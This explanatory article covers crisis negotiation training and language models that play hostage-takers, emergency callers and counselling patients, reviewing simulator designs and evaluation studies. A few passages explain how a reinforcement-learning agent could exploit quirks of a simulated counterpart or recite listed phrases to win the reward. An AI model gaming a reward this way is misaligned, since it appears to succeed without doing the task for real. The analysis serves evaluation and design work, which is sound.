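# Language models as simulated adversaries and counterparts in negotiation and crisis training

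## Crisis negotiation and why it is practised in simulation

In crisis negotiation, a police officer tries to end a dangerous standoff by talking to the person involved, whom police call the subject. The subject may be holding hostages, barricaded in a house, or threatening to jump from a bridge. Negotiators learn mostly through role-play, with a colleague or an actor as the subject. Language models can now play the subject too, and AI systems that negotiate can practise against them.

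Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano (2005), in *Crisis (hostage) Negotiation*, describe most hostage-takers as people whose ways of coping have failed and who act on emotion more than reason. The negotiator's main job is to help them think clearly again. That means making contact, building rapport, gaining time, calming the strongest feelings and collecting information to guide the police's next steps. The trigger is often a personal crisis, and *Hostage negotiator resilience* lists lost relationships, lost jobs, money trouble, failing health and the prospect of prison. Bargaining over captives is a small part of the work. Roush (2002), in *Different Mindset*, reports FBI statistics on about 3,000 incidents, of which only 12 percent were hostage situations. In most incidents the subject's biggest demand is that the police leave, so an officer has little to bargain with.

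Crisis negotiation dates from the early 1970s. The police psychologist Webster (2004) traces it to the killings at the Munich Olympics and a couple of disastrous sieges in New York, after which Harvey Schlossberg and Frank Bolz of the New York police began to talk with barricaded subjects instead of gradually applying force. A hijacking from the same period became a standard example of what to avoid. The FBI chose force, and three people died. A US appeals court later found that the agents had turned a successful "waiting game" into a "shooting match" (quoted in *Behaviour Change*, 2025).

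### Why the job itself teaches slowly

Incidents are rare for any one officer. Police Chief Magazine's *Police Hostage (Crisis) Negotiators in the US* presents a survey of 514 negotiators in 38 states. Seventy percent had answered 30 or fewer callouts in their whole time in the role, and only 39 percent had ever faced a hostage situation. A third had never been the primary negotiator, who does the talking. Even so, respondents rated their preparedness for the next hostage situation at just under 4 out of 5 on average.

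Even small mistakes in a crisis negotiation can get people killed. Miller's *Hostage Negotiation* (2005) identifies three especially dangerous periods: the first 15 to 45 minutes, the surrender, and any armed assault to free the hostages. An otherwise successful negotiation can still go wrong during the surrender, when everyone is on edge and the two sides have to coordinate their movements. Word choice matters throughout. *Crisis Negotiations* (2023), a Los Angeles police course outline, lists "felonies" for negotiators to avoid, including asking "Can I get you anything?", mentioning "hostages", and calling the subject "buddy" or "pal".

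An officer who says the wrong thing cannot go back and try another sentence, so he seldom finds out which of his sentences were wrong. According to Miller, containment and negotiation resolve 95 percent of hostage crises without a death. If that rate held for every kind of callout, a negotiator who had worked 30 of them could expect one or two to have ended in a death, and could not tell whether anything he said had made the difference. He would learn little more from the callouts that ended well. Webster listened to tapes of real incidents and heard negotiators miss "scores of perfect opportunities" in cases that still had good outcomes.

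Pooling the records of many officers helps somewhat. In *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents*, Neller and colleagues (2021) analysed 7,216 incidents that agencies had reported to the FBI over 35 years. They used the data to build two statistical tools, one to estimate the chance of a negotiated end and the other to estimate the risk of violence. Because agencies report voluntarily, the incidents may not be representative, and Neller and colleagues expect the data to contain gaps and coding errors. Even perfect records would only link the circumstances of an incident to how it ended, and would not let an officer say something, hear the answer, and try again.

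### Active listening and the stairway

Negotiators practise active listening most, a set of habits borrowed from counselling that show a speaker he has been heard and understood. The FBI teaches eight of them under the acronym MOREPIES. The definitions below roughly follow Poorboy and Quinby's *The Aspirin of Crisis Negotiation*, and most of the sample phrases come from the Los Angeles outline.

- **Minimal encouragers:** short signals such as "And?" or "Uh-huh" that keep the subject talking.
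- **Open-ended questions:** questions that call for a story and not a yes or no, such as "What happened today?"
- **Reflecting**, or mirroring: repeating the subject's last word or phrase. (The Los Angeles course uses the term more loosely, for giving back the essence of what he said.)
- **Emotional labelling:** naming the feeling, as in "It sounds like you are upset because you were let go."
- **Paraphrasing:** putting the subject's meaning into the negotiator's own words.
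- **I-statements:** speaking from the negotiator's own side, as in "I would feel much better if you put the gun down."
- **Effective pauses:** silence that invites the subject to go on.
- **Summary:** restating both the content and the emotion of what the subject has told so far.

Active listening is the first step of the Behavioral Change Stairway Model, which the FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit developed. The later steps are empathy, rapport, influence and behavioural change. By listening, the negotiator comes to understand the subject's feelings and situation, which the model calls empathy. When the subject can notice this empathy, it produces rapport, a degree of trust between the two. Only then does the negotiator have influence, meaning that the subject will consider his suggestions. In the last step, the subject acts on a suggestion by letting a hostage go or walking out. Vecchi and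 colleagues stress that the steps happen in order and that each builds on the ones before it. A negotiator who opens with a solution, even a sensible one, has skipped most of these steps, and FBI instructors count early problem-solving as a fault.

The evidence for active listening in crisis negotiation is thinner than its place in training would suggest. Poorboy, himself a police sergeant, and Quinby know of no empirical research on whether it works there; the support they cite comes from police interviews and from surveys in which negotiators rate its importance. It is also unclear whether negotiators use it much. Webster collected tapes from 15 trained Canadian negotiators, who averaged six years in the role, and marked every speaking turn. He expected a quarter of the turns to contain an active listening skill, which he thought was a conservative guess, but only 13 percent did. Two thirds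 of those were minimal encouragers, and without them he put the rate at about 6 percent, though his own breakdown gives something nearer 4. The other turns contained questions, advice, explanation, warnings and the like.

Webster acknowledges that this was a small project, that he was the main rater, that the sample was not random, and that none of the 15 incidents involved a hostage. He also says timing may matter more than frequency, in which case a low count would prove little. Still, a practice partner for negotiators that calms down whenever it hears an emotional label teaches the stairway as doctrine describes it, and nobody has properly tested whether real subjects respond that way.

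### Role-play and the 2005 test

Van Hasselt and Romano (2004), in *Role-Playing*, concede that observing officers in real incidents would be a better way to evaluate them, but that such incidents are too rare. Trainers therefore use role-play to evaluate and correct officers. The trainer explains the skills, demonstrates them, sets up a scenario, gives feedback, and records the session so that officers can hear themselves. The person who plays the subject on the trainers' instructions is called a confederate, a term from psychology experiments.

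In the Los Angeles course, instructors divide the class into three groups and run three scenarios in two hours: a domestic violence case, a suspect with a lighter and an unknown clear fluid, and a search warrant at the home of a man with a registered hunting rifle. The instructors both play the subjects and grade the students. One student talks while the others watch, and the instructor switches to another student partway through. The two hours include the discussions afterwards, so each student speaks for a few minutes. More elaborate exercises take far more expert time. At the two-day competition that Poorboy and Quinby studied, 22 teams negotiated with actors and were assessed by 63 judges, each with at least ten years' experience as a negotiator.

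A confederate can also become predictable. A student who goes fourth has already heard how the confederate answered the first three. When the confederate is also the instructor who gives the marks, students presumably benefit from learning what that instructor likes to hear. One judge at the competition seems to have noticed something similar, and advised a team to use the listening skills to move the conversation forward rather than as items to tick off.

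Van Hasselt, Baker and colleagues (2005) observed in *Development and Validation of a Role-Play Test for Assessing Crisis (Hostage) Negotiation* that trainers used role-play everywhere but had rarely checked whether performance in it reflected negotiating skill. They wrote a standard test with items based on real negotiations by the FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit, and gave it to 25 FBI agents with no formal negotiation training and 25 expert FBI negotiators. A test of negotiating skill should at least tell these two groups apart, and this one did. The experts did more paraphrasing, emotion labelling and reflecting, and used more active listening overall.

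The result is real but limited, and Van Hasselt and colleagues themselves called the support preliminary. The test counts active listening, and the experts had presumably spent years in an organisation that teaches it, so their higher scores show that the test detects the training. A comparison of experts with novices cannot show whether officers who score well also bring more people out alive. The follow-up has the same limit. *Crisis (Hostage) Negotiation Training* (Van Hasselt, Baker and colleagues, 2006) tested 45 agents before and after the FBI's two-week course and found that they listened more and rushed less into problem-solving, but this was again measured in role-play.

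It is also unclear how closely role-play conversations resemble real ones. *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk* (Stokoe, 2013) compared recordings of real British police interviews with recordings of training interviews. The openings were broadly alike, but the design and organisation of the talk differed. *Assessing health professionals' communication through role-play* (Atkins, 2018) made a similar comparison for family doctors and noted that there was little linguistic research on the question, although medical schools and examiners use simulated patients widely. People also behave differently when they know that someone is assessing them. In *The impact of assessment procedures*, an experiment with more than 200 students, those who took part in a role-play or an arranged first meeting scored higher on several measures of social skill than those who chatted in a waiting room, unaware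 that they were being observed. Students also differed most from one another in the waiting room. Trainers who see officers only in role-play may therefore overestimate their skill and underestimate the differences between them.

Role-play with people is already a simulation, and trainers have mostly taken its fidelity (how closely the role-player's behaviour matches that of real subjects) for granted. A language model playing the subject should be compared with the police sergeant who would otherwise play the part, since neither is really a desperate person with a gun. A fair comparison would test whether the model behaves more like real subjects than the sergeant does, or about as much like them while being available every evening at little cost.

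### A language model as the other party

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The text it receives before it answers, called the prompt, can describe a character. The Los Angeles instructors give their class such a description for one exercise: a 40-year-old man has barricaded himself in his home and fired a shot inside, he has recently learned that his wife had been unfaithful for five years, and he says that he will kill the police. Given these few lines and an instruction to answer as this man would, a language model can produce his side of the phone call. Its answers are plausible continuations of the description, but they may not be what such a man would say, and there are better designs than a single descriptive paragraph.

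A model in this role is a *simulated counterpart*, whether it plays a hostage-taker, an emergency caller or the other side in a salary negotiation. A person, the *trainee*, may practise with it, as officers now practise with confederates. An AI system, the *agent*, may also practise with it, either to learn to negotiate or to show how well it negotiates.

Agents often learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a score. The agent and its counterpart talk until the incident ends, and the agent then receives a number, the *reward*, which is perhaps one if the subject surrenders and zero if he starts shooting. Over many such conversations, the training procedure makes the kinds of utterance that tended to precede high rewards more likely and the others less likely. The resulting rule for choosing the agent's next utterance is its *policy*. The policy is learned from the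 reward and the counterpart's reactions rather than written by hand, so if the counterpart reacts oddly, the agent will learn a policy suited to those odd reactions.

The comparison with the sergeant is therefore more reassuring for trainees than for agents. A trainee has a few conversations with the simulated counterpart and can compare them with a lifetime of dealing with people. An agent may have many thousands, and its reward depends on the counterpart's reactions in every one, so it has far more opportunity to find and exploit a quirk that real people do not share.

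Engineers use the term *sim-to-real gap* for the difference between how something behaves or succeeds in simulation and how it does in reality. The term is familiar from robotics, where a robot that walks perfectly in a physics simulator may fall over on a real floor. Roboticists can measure the gap by testing the robot on that floor a hundred times and counting the falls. Researchers cannot repeat a real hostage incident this way, so they have to estimate the gap indirectly, from recordings of past incidents or from conversations with volunteers whose lives are not at stake.

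## How a simulated hostage-taker, suspect or caller is built

The language model is only one part of a simulated counterpart. Other programs turn the officer's speech into text, track the subject's anger, read the subject's replies aloud and end the exercise. Designers choose these parts separately, and they produce much of what a trainee takes for the subject's character.

An invented case shows how the parts fit together. Ray is 52. The factory where he worked for 24 years has dismissed him by letter, and he has barricaded himself in his house with a hunting rifle. The designer sets his starting agitation at 7 on a scale from 0 (calm) to 10.

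### From the officer's voice to Ray's reply

A turn starts when the officer speaks and a speech recognition program transcribes his words. The transcript doesn't record his tone, so a system that works from text alone cannot react to whether he murmurs "Ray, put the rifle down" or shouts it.

*From Multimodal Signals to Adaptive XR Experiences for De-escalation Training* (Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality police trainer under development at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin. Besides the officer's words, the system measures loudness and pitch, follows the officer's posture with cameras, and records skin conductance, which rises with arousal. In the paper's hypothetical example, an officer addresses an agitated citizen with the informal German "du", raises his voice and crosses his arms. The program treats the combination as growing frustration, and the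 virtual citizen steps back, looks away for a moment and speaks more quietly. The program then makes no further change for about five seconds, so that a passing fluctuation does not set off another reaction. Using more signals also introduces more errors. The classifier for formal and informal address was right 68 percent of the time, and the one for facial emotion scored 51 out of 100 on a measure averaged over seven categories. Nierula and colleagues are still working out how to combine the signals.

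The designer writes most of the prompt in advance, and the officer's words are added to it. The prompt opens with the scenario brief, which describes the house, the rifle, the letter and the police outside. It also contains private facts that the officer has to find out. For example, Ray expects the police to shoot him the moment he opens the door, and the designer can add that he admits this only if someone asks what is keeping him inside. Without private facts, the model makes up answers to the officer's questions, and it may answer the same question differently ten minutes later. Training departments often have briefs ready. Instructors at 911 call centres improvise calls from a large booklet of scenarios, and George Mason University's *Dialing up new 9-1-1 training with AI* (2025) describes a voicebot caller whose developers gave it that booklet.

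The persona describes how the subject talks. Ray swears, speaks in short sentences and changes the subject when anyone mentions his daughter. A designer who keeps the persona separate from the brief can reuse Ray in a different incident, or replace him with a frightened 19-year-old in the same house.

When the background runs to many pages, the designer can store it as separate passages and have a search program pick the relevant ones at each turn, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The program converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the officer's sentence the same way and copies the passages with the most similar lists into the prompt. If the officer mentions the factory, the model receives the passage about the letter.

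The next part is the emotional state. Ray's is an agitation score that stays between 0 and 10. A program checks each of the officer's utterances and lowers the score by 1 for a validating sentence, raises it by 2 for a threat, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

new agitation = old agitation + change

The officer says, "Twenty-four years, and they told you in a letter. Anyone would be furious." This validates Ray's anger and lowers his agitation from 7 to 6. Then the officer loses patience and says, "You have five minutes before we come in." The threat adds 2, which puts Ray at 8. The officer has to validate Ray's anger twice to undo one threat, a ratio the designer only guessed at.

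The program also needs some way to recognise a validating sentence, and the simplest is a list of phrases. A list containing "anyone would be furious" would catch the officer's sentence but miss "I'd have thrown the letter back at them", even though Ray might like that better. A second language model could classify the officer's sentences instead. It would catch more paraphrases, but it would add delay and its errors would be harder to trace.

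The language model receives the number as an instruction. At 6 the prompt might say that Ray is bitter but willing to talk, and at 8 that he shouts and refuses to answer questions. The model then writes his line, which might be "They spelled my name wrong on it" at 6 and "Come in, then. See what happens." at 8. A speech program reads the line aloud, faster and at a higher pitch when the number is high. Each step adds a delay, and because people in ordinary conversation usually answer within a fraction of a second, an officer may mistake the delay for sulking.

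The designer also has to decide when Ray comes out. Here, he does so once his agitation has been 3 or lower for two turns in a row and the officer has explained how he can leave the house safely. From an agitation of 8, five validating sentences bring him to 3 and a sixth brings him to 2, but he stays inside if the officer has not asked what is keeping him there and so has not talked him through the surrender. Without the second condition, six validating sentences would bring him out whatever else the officer said, and a trainee or an agent could learn to recite them. The designer also needs rules for the other endings. Ray fires if his agitation is at 10 for two turns in a row, and the exercise stops without a result after 80 turns.

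Some designers may prefer to let the language model determine when Ray gives up. His surrender might then seem less mechanical, but nobody could look up why it happened.

Finally, the program scores the officer. It may count his validating sentences, check whether Ray surrendered, or pass the transcript to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades a conversation. If the score counts the same phrases that lower Ray's agitation, a high score and a surrender both mostly reflect how often the officer used those phrases.

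### The Adaptive De-escalation Trainer

Engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington have built a working prototype called the Adaptive De-escalation Trainer. The Fort Worth police gave them teaching materials and transcripts of live conversations, and experts wrote scenarios on subjects such as a mental health crisis or a person with suicidal thoughts. Each scenario contains the subject's history, emotional cues and two lists of phrases. The "success" phrases express empathy or validation, for example, and the "failure" phrases are confrontational or dismissive.

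Google's speech recognition service transcribes what the officer says. A search program retrieves the closest passages from the experts' scenarios, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google model, uses them to write the subject's reply. Another program checks the officer's words for the listed phrases. Success phrases raise the subject's emotional score and failure phrases lower it. The score changes the pitch and speed of the synthetic voice, so the subject sounds distressed, angry or relieved. The designers do not describe a rule for ending the conversation or a way of grading the officer.

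Three serving officers, all men with between 5 and 29 years of service, each had one conversation with the prototype. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.67 for logical replies, 6.00 for the flow of the conversation and 5.67 for a believable persona. The lowest average, 5.33, was for its response to de-escalation tactics, which the trainer is meant to help officers practise. None reported a complete misunderstanding. Replies took 4.3 seconds on average, mostly because of the speech recognition and synthetic voice, and the designers acknowledge that this delay disturbed the conversation.

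The officers also rated how hard the exercise was. On a scale from 0 to 20, mental demand averaged 4.33 and frustration 2.33, but these averages mean little because there were only three officers and their ratings differed a good deal. The designers count the low workload as a sign that the system is practical, but it may also mean that the exercise was too easy for a simulated crisis.

The conversation logs are more informative than the ratings. The designers analysed 26 replies. Only two followed a success phrase, and a program that rates text from -1 to +1 scored both as positive. The designers took this as support for the phrase mechanism. But 75 percent of the other 24 replies, which followed remarks with no listed phrase, were also positive. At that rate, two replies would both be positive by chance 56 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The check also missed the main output, because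 the emotional score controls the voice and the program rated the words. No failure phrase led to a clear response, so the pilot provides almost no evidence of how the subject reacts when an officer handles him badly.

The phrase lists therefore made no difference for 24 of the 26 remarks. At least one officer used no success phrase in his whole conversation. The officers were experienced and presumably showed sympathy in words that were not on the list or, like Webster's taped negotiators, showed it less often than expected. Even so, they rated the clarity of the subject's emotional shifts at 5.67 out of 7. Most of the shifts they noticed must have come from the language model's own wording. The model did well in this respect, but the designers had little control over a subject who was pleasant three times out of four without the officer using a success phrase.

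UTA (2026) announced on 10 September that Shuchi Deb, an associate professor of engineering, had begun testing such a system with the Fort Worth police. According to the announcement, the AI detects when an officer is kind and listening, when he picks up on something the person wants to talk about, and when he fails to connect, and it steers the conversation accordingly. UTA does not explain how the AI does this, and reports neither results nor the number of officers involved. A list of phrases could hardly detect that an officer has followed up the right topic, so either the system has changed since the pilot or the announcement overstates what it can do.

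Two local outlets reported on the tool on 22 September. Corning (2026) wrote in *Fort Worth police learn de-escalation techniques with AI tool designed at UTA* that officers can use it to practise tense interactions before they meet actual people. WBAP's *Fort Worth Police Turn To AI for Real-Time De-Escalation Training* (2026) reported that it also scores officers' words in real time, which would be an addition to the prototype. A federal grant of $758,653 to the police department funds the work. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Reality Based Training Project* (2023) lists virtual-reality equipment, a research partnership and an evaluation of the curriculum among the grant's purposes, so evaluation results may follow.

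### Learning from records of real conversations

The Arlington prototype is a *role-playing simulator*, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a certain person. Developers train such models to be helpful and polite, and the politeness is hard to remove. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 2.5, an officer's order to a driver to get out of the car. It produced "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request." After further training on real encounters, the same model produced "I ain't getting out! You tell me why you stopped me first!" A model trained further on records of what real people said is a *fine-tuned simulator*.

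The records are hard to get because privacy rules keep most body-camera footage from researchers. Hasan and colleagues, who are also at Arlington and include Deb, instead collected and transcribed about 5,000 videos from 23 sources on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. A language model then marked each transcript for 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether police were present and whether the situation escalated. The researchers applied fixed rules to these marks to discard advertisements, commentary and uneventful footage, which left 1,500 encounters between police and civilians, averaging 18 minutes each. They also removed trailers and narration, and replaced names and places with placeholders.

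Two people checked a sample of 100 videos. The transcripts had fewer than one wrong word in a hundred, but a 6 to 8 percent error rate in identifying the speaker, so the civilian's lines probably include some of the officer's. The selection of videos is a bigger worry, because people upload videos that are worth watching and the filter then removed encounters without enough tension. The incidents also range from traffic stops to mental health crises, and a man arguing about a speeding ticket may not be a good guide to how Ray would behave.

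Each fine-tuning example consists of a conversation up to some point and the words the civilian actually said next, and training adjusts the model to make those words more probable. Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 1,350 of the encounters. All five had fewer than 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because the researchers wanted models small enough to run on a virtual-reality headset without a network connection. The fine-tuned models answered in 0.30 to 0.44 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model accessed over the internet. These times exclude speech recognition and the synthetic voice, which were the slowest steps in the earlier prototype.

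Politeness is only one of the ways in which models differ from people in distress. Li, Liu and Huang (2025), in *VicSim*, worked on emotion and grammar. Their records were text chats from 2018 and 2019 in which people reported noise, theft, drugs and similar incidents to safety staff, mostly at universities. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write the reporting person's messages, and then trained it against a second model, the discriminator. The discriminator receives a message and estimates the probability, D, that a real person wrote it. Training pushes down a number called the loss, and each model has its own:

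- **Discriminator:** -log D(real message) - log(1 - D(generated message))
- **Message writer:** -log D(generated message)

If the discriminator gives a generated message a 0.1 probability of being written by a person, the writer's loss is about 2.3, using natural logarithms. If the writer changes its style and the probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. In this process, called adversarial training, the writer moves towards messages that the discriminator cannot distinguish from a person's, while the discriminator keeps learning to find the remaining differences. Li and colleagues first trained the discriminator to recognise emotions and common grammar mistakes so that it would pick up differences in these.

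Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024) built *Sim911*, a simulated emergency caller, on GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, without retraining it. They supplied the model with material from 11,841 recorded calls to Nashville's emergency centre and tagged the calls by incident, circumstances and caller, using labels such as "anxious", "non-native speaker" and "unhoused". For an exercise about a crash in severe weather with an unhoused caller who speaks little English, the program retrieves past calls with matching tags and puts examples into the prompt.

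The system also gives the model a list of real local addresses and a map, because the trainee has to send an ambulance to the address and GPT-4o tends to invent streets without such help. Before the trainee receives a reply, other programs check that it is correctly formatted, fits the incident and uses an address that exists. If a check fails, the model writes a new reply, with a limit of three attempts.

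One reason for this effort is staff time. In Nashville each trainee does about 60 practice calls of three and a half minutes, and each call occupies two experienced colleagues, which adds up to 84 staff hours for a class of 12. The human role-players also covered only 40 types of incident in initial training, although Chen and colleagues found more than 200 in the recordings.

### Resemblance to a transcript and realism

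The easiest way to test a simulated counterpart is to give it a real officer's line and compare its reply with what the real civilian said. Hasan and colleagues did this with the 150 encounters they had kept out of training. ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measure how much the two replies share the same words in the same order. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, and BERTScore compares meaning. Two LLM judges then rated the replies for realism, and two human experts did the same for a smaller sample. The table gives the results for the best of the team's five models.

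| Measure | Qwen 2.5 before fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 after fine-tuning | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (0–100) | 11.2 | 15.7 | 12.4 |
| BLEU-4 (0–100) | 0.9 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| METEOR (0–100) | 15.7 | 19.4 | 13.2 |
| BERTScore (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Realism, Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge (0–100) | 35.4 | 62.1 | 55.4 |
| Realism, GPT-5.4 as judge (0–100) | 34.8 | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| Human experts (out of 5) | below 2.31 | 4.28 | 3.90 |

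Fine-tuning improved Qwen on every measure. Without it, Qwen came closer to the transcript than Gemini did by METEOR and BERTScore, but both judges and both experts found Gemini far more realistic. A frightened driver could say many things, and the transcript contains only one of them, so a believable reply can score badly for overlap and a stilted one can score reasonably well.

The human ratings are the best evidence of realism for any of these systems. A police de-escalation instructor and a crisis intervention specialist rated replies from five models in 12 encounters, without knowing which model had written which. They largely agreed with each other, and their ratings correlated with those of the LLM judges (0.81). But there were only two raters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was older than either LLM judge, so the result does not show that a small fine-tuned model would beat the best general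 ones.

In the main test, the officer's lines also stay fixed. Whatever the model produces, the next line is what the real officer said to the real civilian. The test can therefore show whether a reply suits an officer who shouted, but not how the same civilian would have reacted if the officer had spoken gently. Trainees need a practice partner that can show them that difference.

Hasan and colleagues ran a second test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro played the officer and the conversation could develop freely. The fine-tuned Qwen scored highest on both realism and de-escalation rate. The de-escalation rate is an odd measure of success, because a simulated civilian who calms down more often is better only if real civilians calm down that often too. The researchers write that nobody should regard the benchmark as validated for training in the field, and that its effect on officers is an open question.

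Sim911's similarity scores are much higher, and perhaps too high. Chen and colleagues took 2,641 past calls, used scripts to repeat the call-taker's questions, and compared the simulated caller's answers with the originals. They report a METEOR score of 0.85 (85 on the table's scale), against 0.12 for GPT-4o without the added parts. The difference in tasks may explain some of the gap, since a caller giving an address has less freedom than a driver in an argument. But the test calls also come from the same archive and the same months as the calls in the knowledge base. If the two sets overlapped, the program could retrieve the same call that its answers were then compared with. The score fell to 0.19 when the researchers switched retrieval off, which is consistent with such an overlap.

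The test of addresses is more convincing. Google Maps could locate 99 percent of the places that the full system gave, but only 61 percent of those from plain GPT-4o. This measures accuracy rather than realism, but accuracy may matter more to a dispatcher. Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier could recover the caller's tags from the text much more often with the full system. However, a classifier can recognise a stereotype of a poor or mentally ill caller as easily as an accurate portrayal, so this result is little evidence of whether such callers would recognise themselves.

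Adversarial training made VicSim's grammar more like that of real messages, but the model still made too few mistakes. Only about 4 percent of the real messages were free of grammar mistakes, compared with more than 88 percent of VicSim's messages without adversarial training and more than 55 percent with it. The most common human mistake was a missing full stop, which is inaudible in speech, so some of this improvement would make no difference in a spoken exercise. VicSim's messages were also too long, at 17 words on average against 10 for people.

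VicSim's messages, like those of real users, expressed most of their negative emotion in the earlier part of a chat. GPT-4's did not. But VicSim's messages were more emotional than people's overall, particularly when it made things up. When asked about two loose dogs that its scenario did not describe, it supplied a colour, a size and a breed. Among messages with few facts from the scenario, 68 percent of VicSim's expressed negative emotion, compared with 22 percent of the human ones.

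Li and colleagues then asked online workers to rate the last message in a chat without telling them who had written it. The raters judged GPT-4's messages significantly more machine-like than the human ones, but found no significant difference between VicSim's messages and people's. This is a weak test of realism, because failing to find a difference does not establish that there is none, and some raters said they did not know how people write in an emergency. The raters also favored detailed messages. When a dispatcher asked about an object, a real user wrote hesitantly that it was like a pipe, maybe a hookah. The raters found this less human than VicSim's answer, which described a small silver tube with a blue light and added "I'm pretty sure it was a crack pipe".

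Ten staff at Nashville's emergency centre, who know what callers sound like, rated Sim911's realism 4.50 out of 5. Nine considered it at least as good as human-led training, and one was impressed that a simulated child refused to do anything until his mother arrived. Six of the ten were training officers and only two were trainees. The scale was also lopsided, with "neutral" at 2 and three favourable answers above it. By the time of the ratings, the centre had used Sim911 in four training classes, for about 27 hours in total.

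## What people learn from practising with a simulated counterpart

Practice with a simulated counterpart can be evaluated at four levels, each giving stronger evidence than the last that it works. The first is whether trainees say that they liked the practice, found it realistic or feel more confident. The second is whether they do better in a conversation with another simulation, and the third is whether they do better with a live person playing a part. The fourth is whether they do better in the field, for example whether the subject comes out of the house or the ambulance goes to the right address. Success at one level makes success at the next more likely but does not establish it. Most studies so far measure only trainees' ratings or their performance with a second simulation. Many of the studies come from counselling, where students are easier to recruit than hostage negotiators and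 learn much the same listening skills.

### What trainees say about it

The three-officer pilot in Texas and the staff ratings of Sim911 provide the lowest level of evidence about what trainees learn. The study by Hasan and colleagues provides no such evidence, because experts rated the simulated civilian and no trainee took part.

Two small counselling studies also collected opinions. Villarreal, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Silicon Clients as a Training Tool*, had six graduate students interview two depressed clients, both played by ChatGPT in voice mode. The students rated the clients 4.36 out of 5 after the first interview and 4.69 after the second. Their confidence in their own counselling barely changed (4.06, then 4.01), and the researchers did not test their skill. In *Learning Through Simulation* (2025), students from an online counselling programme in Texas talked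 to "Omar", an anxious 22-year-old played by ChatGPT. They described a safe, low-pressure way to practise, though they found Omar too agreeable. Of the 212 students invited, nine sent in a transcript and four came to the group interview, so those who disliked the idea had probably already dropped out.

Larger studies suggest that such opinions are unreliable. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort simulated people who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. Afterwards, 87 percent believed that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while an LLM judge rated 9 percent as having done so effectively. The judge's ratings may have been too strict, but that alone would not explain why participants' self-ratings were almost unrelated to their scores.

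Students' preferences among exercises may be no better a guide. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 students through five weeks of a graduate psychotherapy course. After each simulated session, the program picked one of four review activities at random. Students rated comparing their own replies with an AI's alternatives highest, at 5.90 out of 7, and gave general reflection without AI feedback 4.61. In the session after the comparison activity, however, they asked fewer strong questions. The trial made about a dozen comparisons of this kind, so one bad result could easily be chance, and the students may have been trying techniques that the scoring program did not count.

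### Ninety-four novice counsellors

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of practice from the effect of feedback. They recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain who had some education in a field such as psychology or social work, but less than a year of counselling experience. In a 75-minute session, each person read a short tutorial, held a 10-minute text chat with a simulated patient, practised with a second for 20 minutes and then had a final 10-minute chat with a third. About half, chosen at random, could read AI feedback on their replies while they practised.

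GPT-4o played the patients, following instructions from experienced counsellors. The practice patient, for instance, was a veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to see his children again. The instructions made the patients respond hesitantly to encouragement, show little insight into their problems and resist suggestions. A smaller model trained on annotated counselling chats gave the feedback. It identified the strengths and weaknesses of a reply, explained what the counsellor should aim for at that point and suggested an alternative wording.

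Other programs then classified every reply in the first and last chats. The table shows how the share of replies with each feature changed, in percentage points. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a change at least this large if there were no real effect.

| Share of replies with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | -9.6 (0.001) | +5.4 (0.117) | 15.0 (0.001) |
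| Strong reflection of what the patient said | +1.4 (0.391) | +3.7 (0.034) | 2.3 (0.323) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.421) | +6.6 (0.018) | 4.1 (0.296) |
| Poor suggestions | -5.9 (0.010) | -5.5 (0.057) | 0.4 (0.910) |

People who practised without feedback showed less empathy at the end than at the beginning. They made fewer poor suggestions, but their questions and reflections did not clearly improve. Their confidence in these exploratory skills still rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7, so a training department that asked only how they felt would have considered the exercise a success.

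The 15-point gap in empathy is the best-supported result. The evidence for gains in questions and reflections is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Neither gain was reliably larger than the change in the group without feedback, and neither p-value is low enough to be significant after the correction for 21 planned comparisons that Louie, Shah and colleagues describe.

Everyone met the same three patients in the same order, and the last was less forthcoming about her feelings, which gave people fewer chances to show empathy. This may explain part of the fall in the group without feedback, but it cannot explain the gap between the groups, since both talked to her.

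A more serious concern is that the feedback model and the scoring programs were trained on the same expert annotations. The feedback group may therefore have learned what these annotators regard as empathy, and people with experience sometimes disagreed. One participant, who had worked with addiction, found the AI's empathetic replies to the veteran "a little scary" and would have called child protection.

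The trial therefore belongs on the second rung. The partner in the final chat was also simulated, the test came minutes after the practice, and no group trained without AI. The trial shows that feedback made a difference among people who practised with simulated patients. It did not test whether either group would do better with a real patient, or better than a class that had practised in pairs.

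### Other tests against a simulation

Kumar and colleagues reached a similar result with people who were not training to be counsellors. Each participant had three four-minute text chats. Between chats, one group received nothing, another watched two videos by a communication expert (57 and 35 seconds long), a third received personal feedback from an AI coach, and a fourth received both the videos and the feedback. The LLM judge scored each conversation for what a supporter should do, such as asking the person to say more, and subtracted points for mistakes such as giving unwanted advice.

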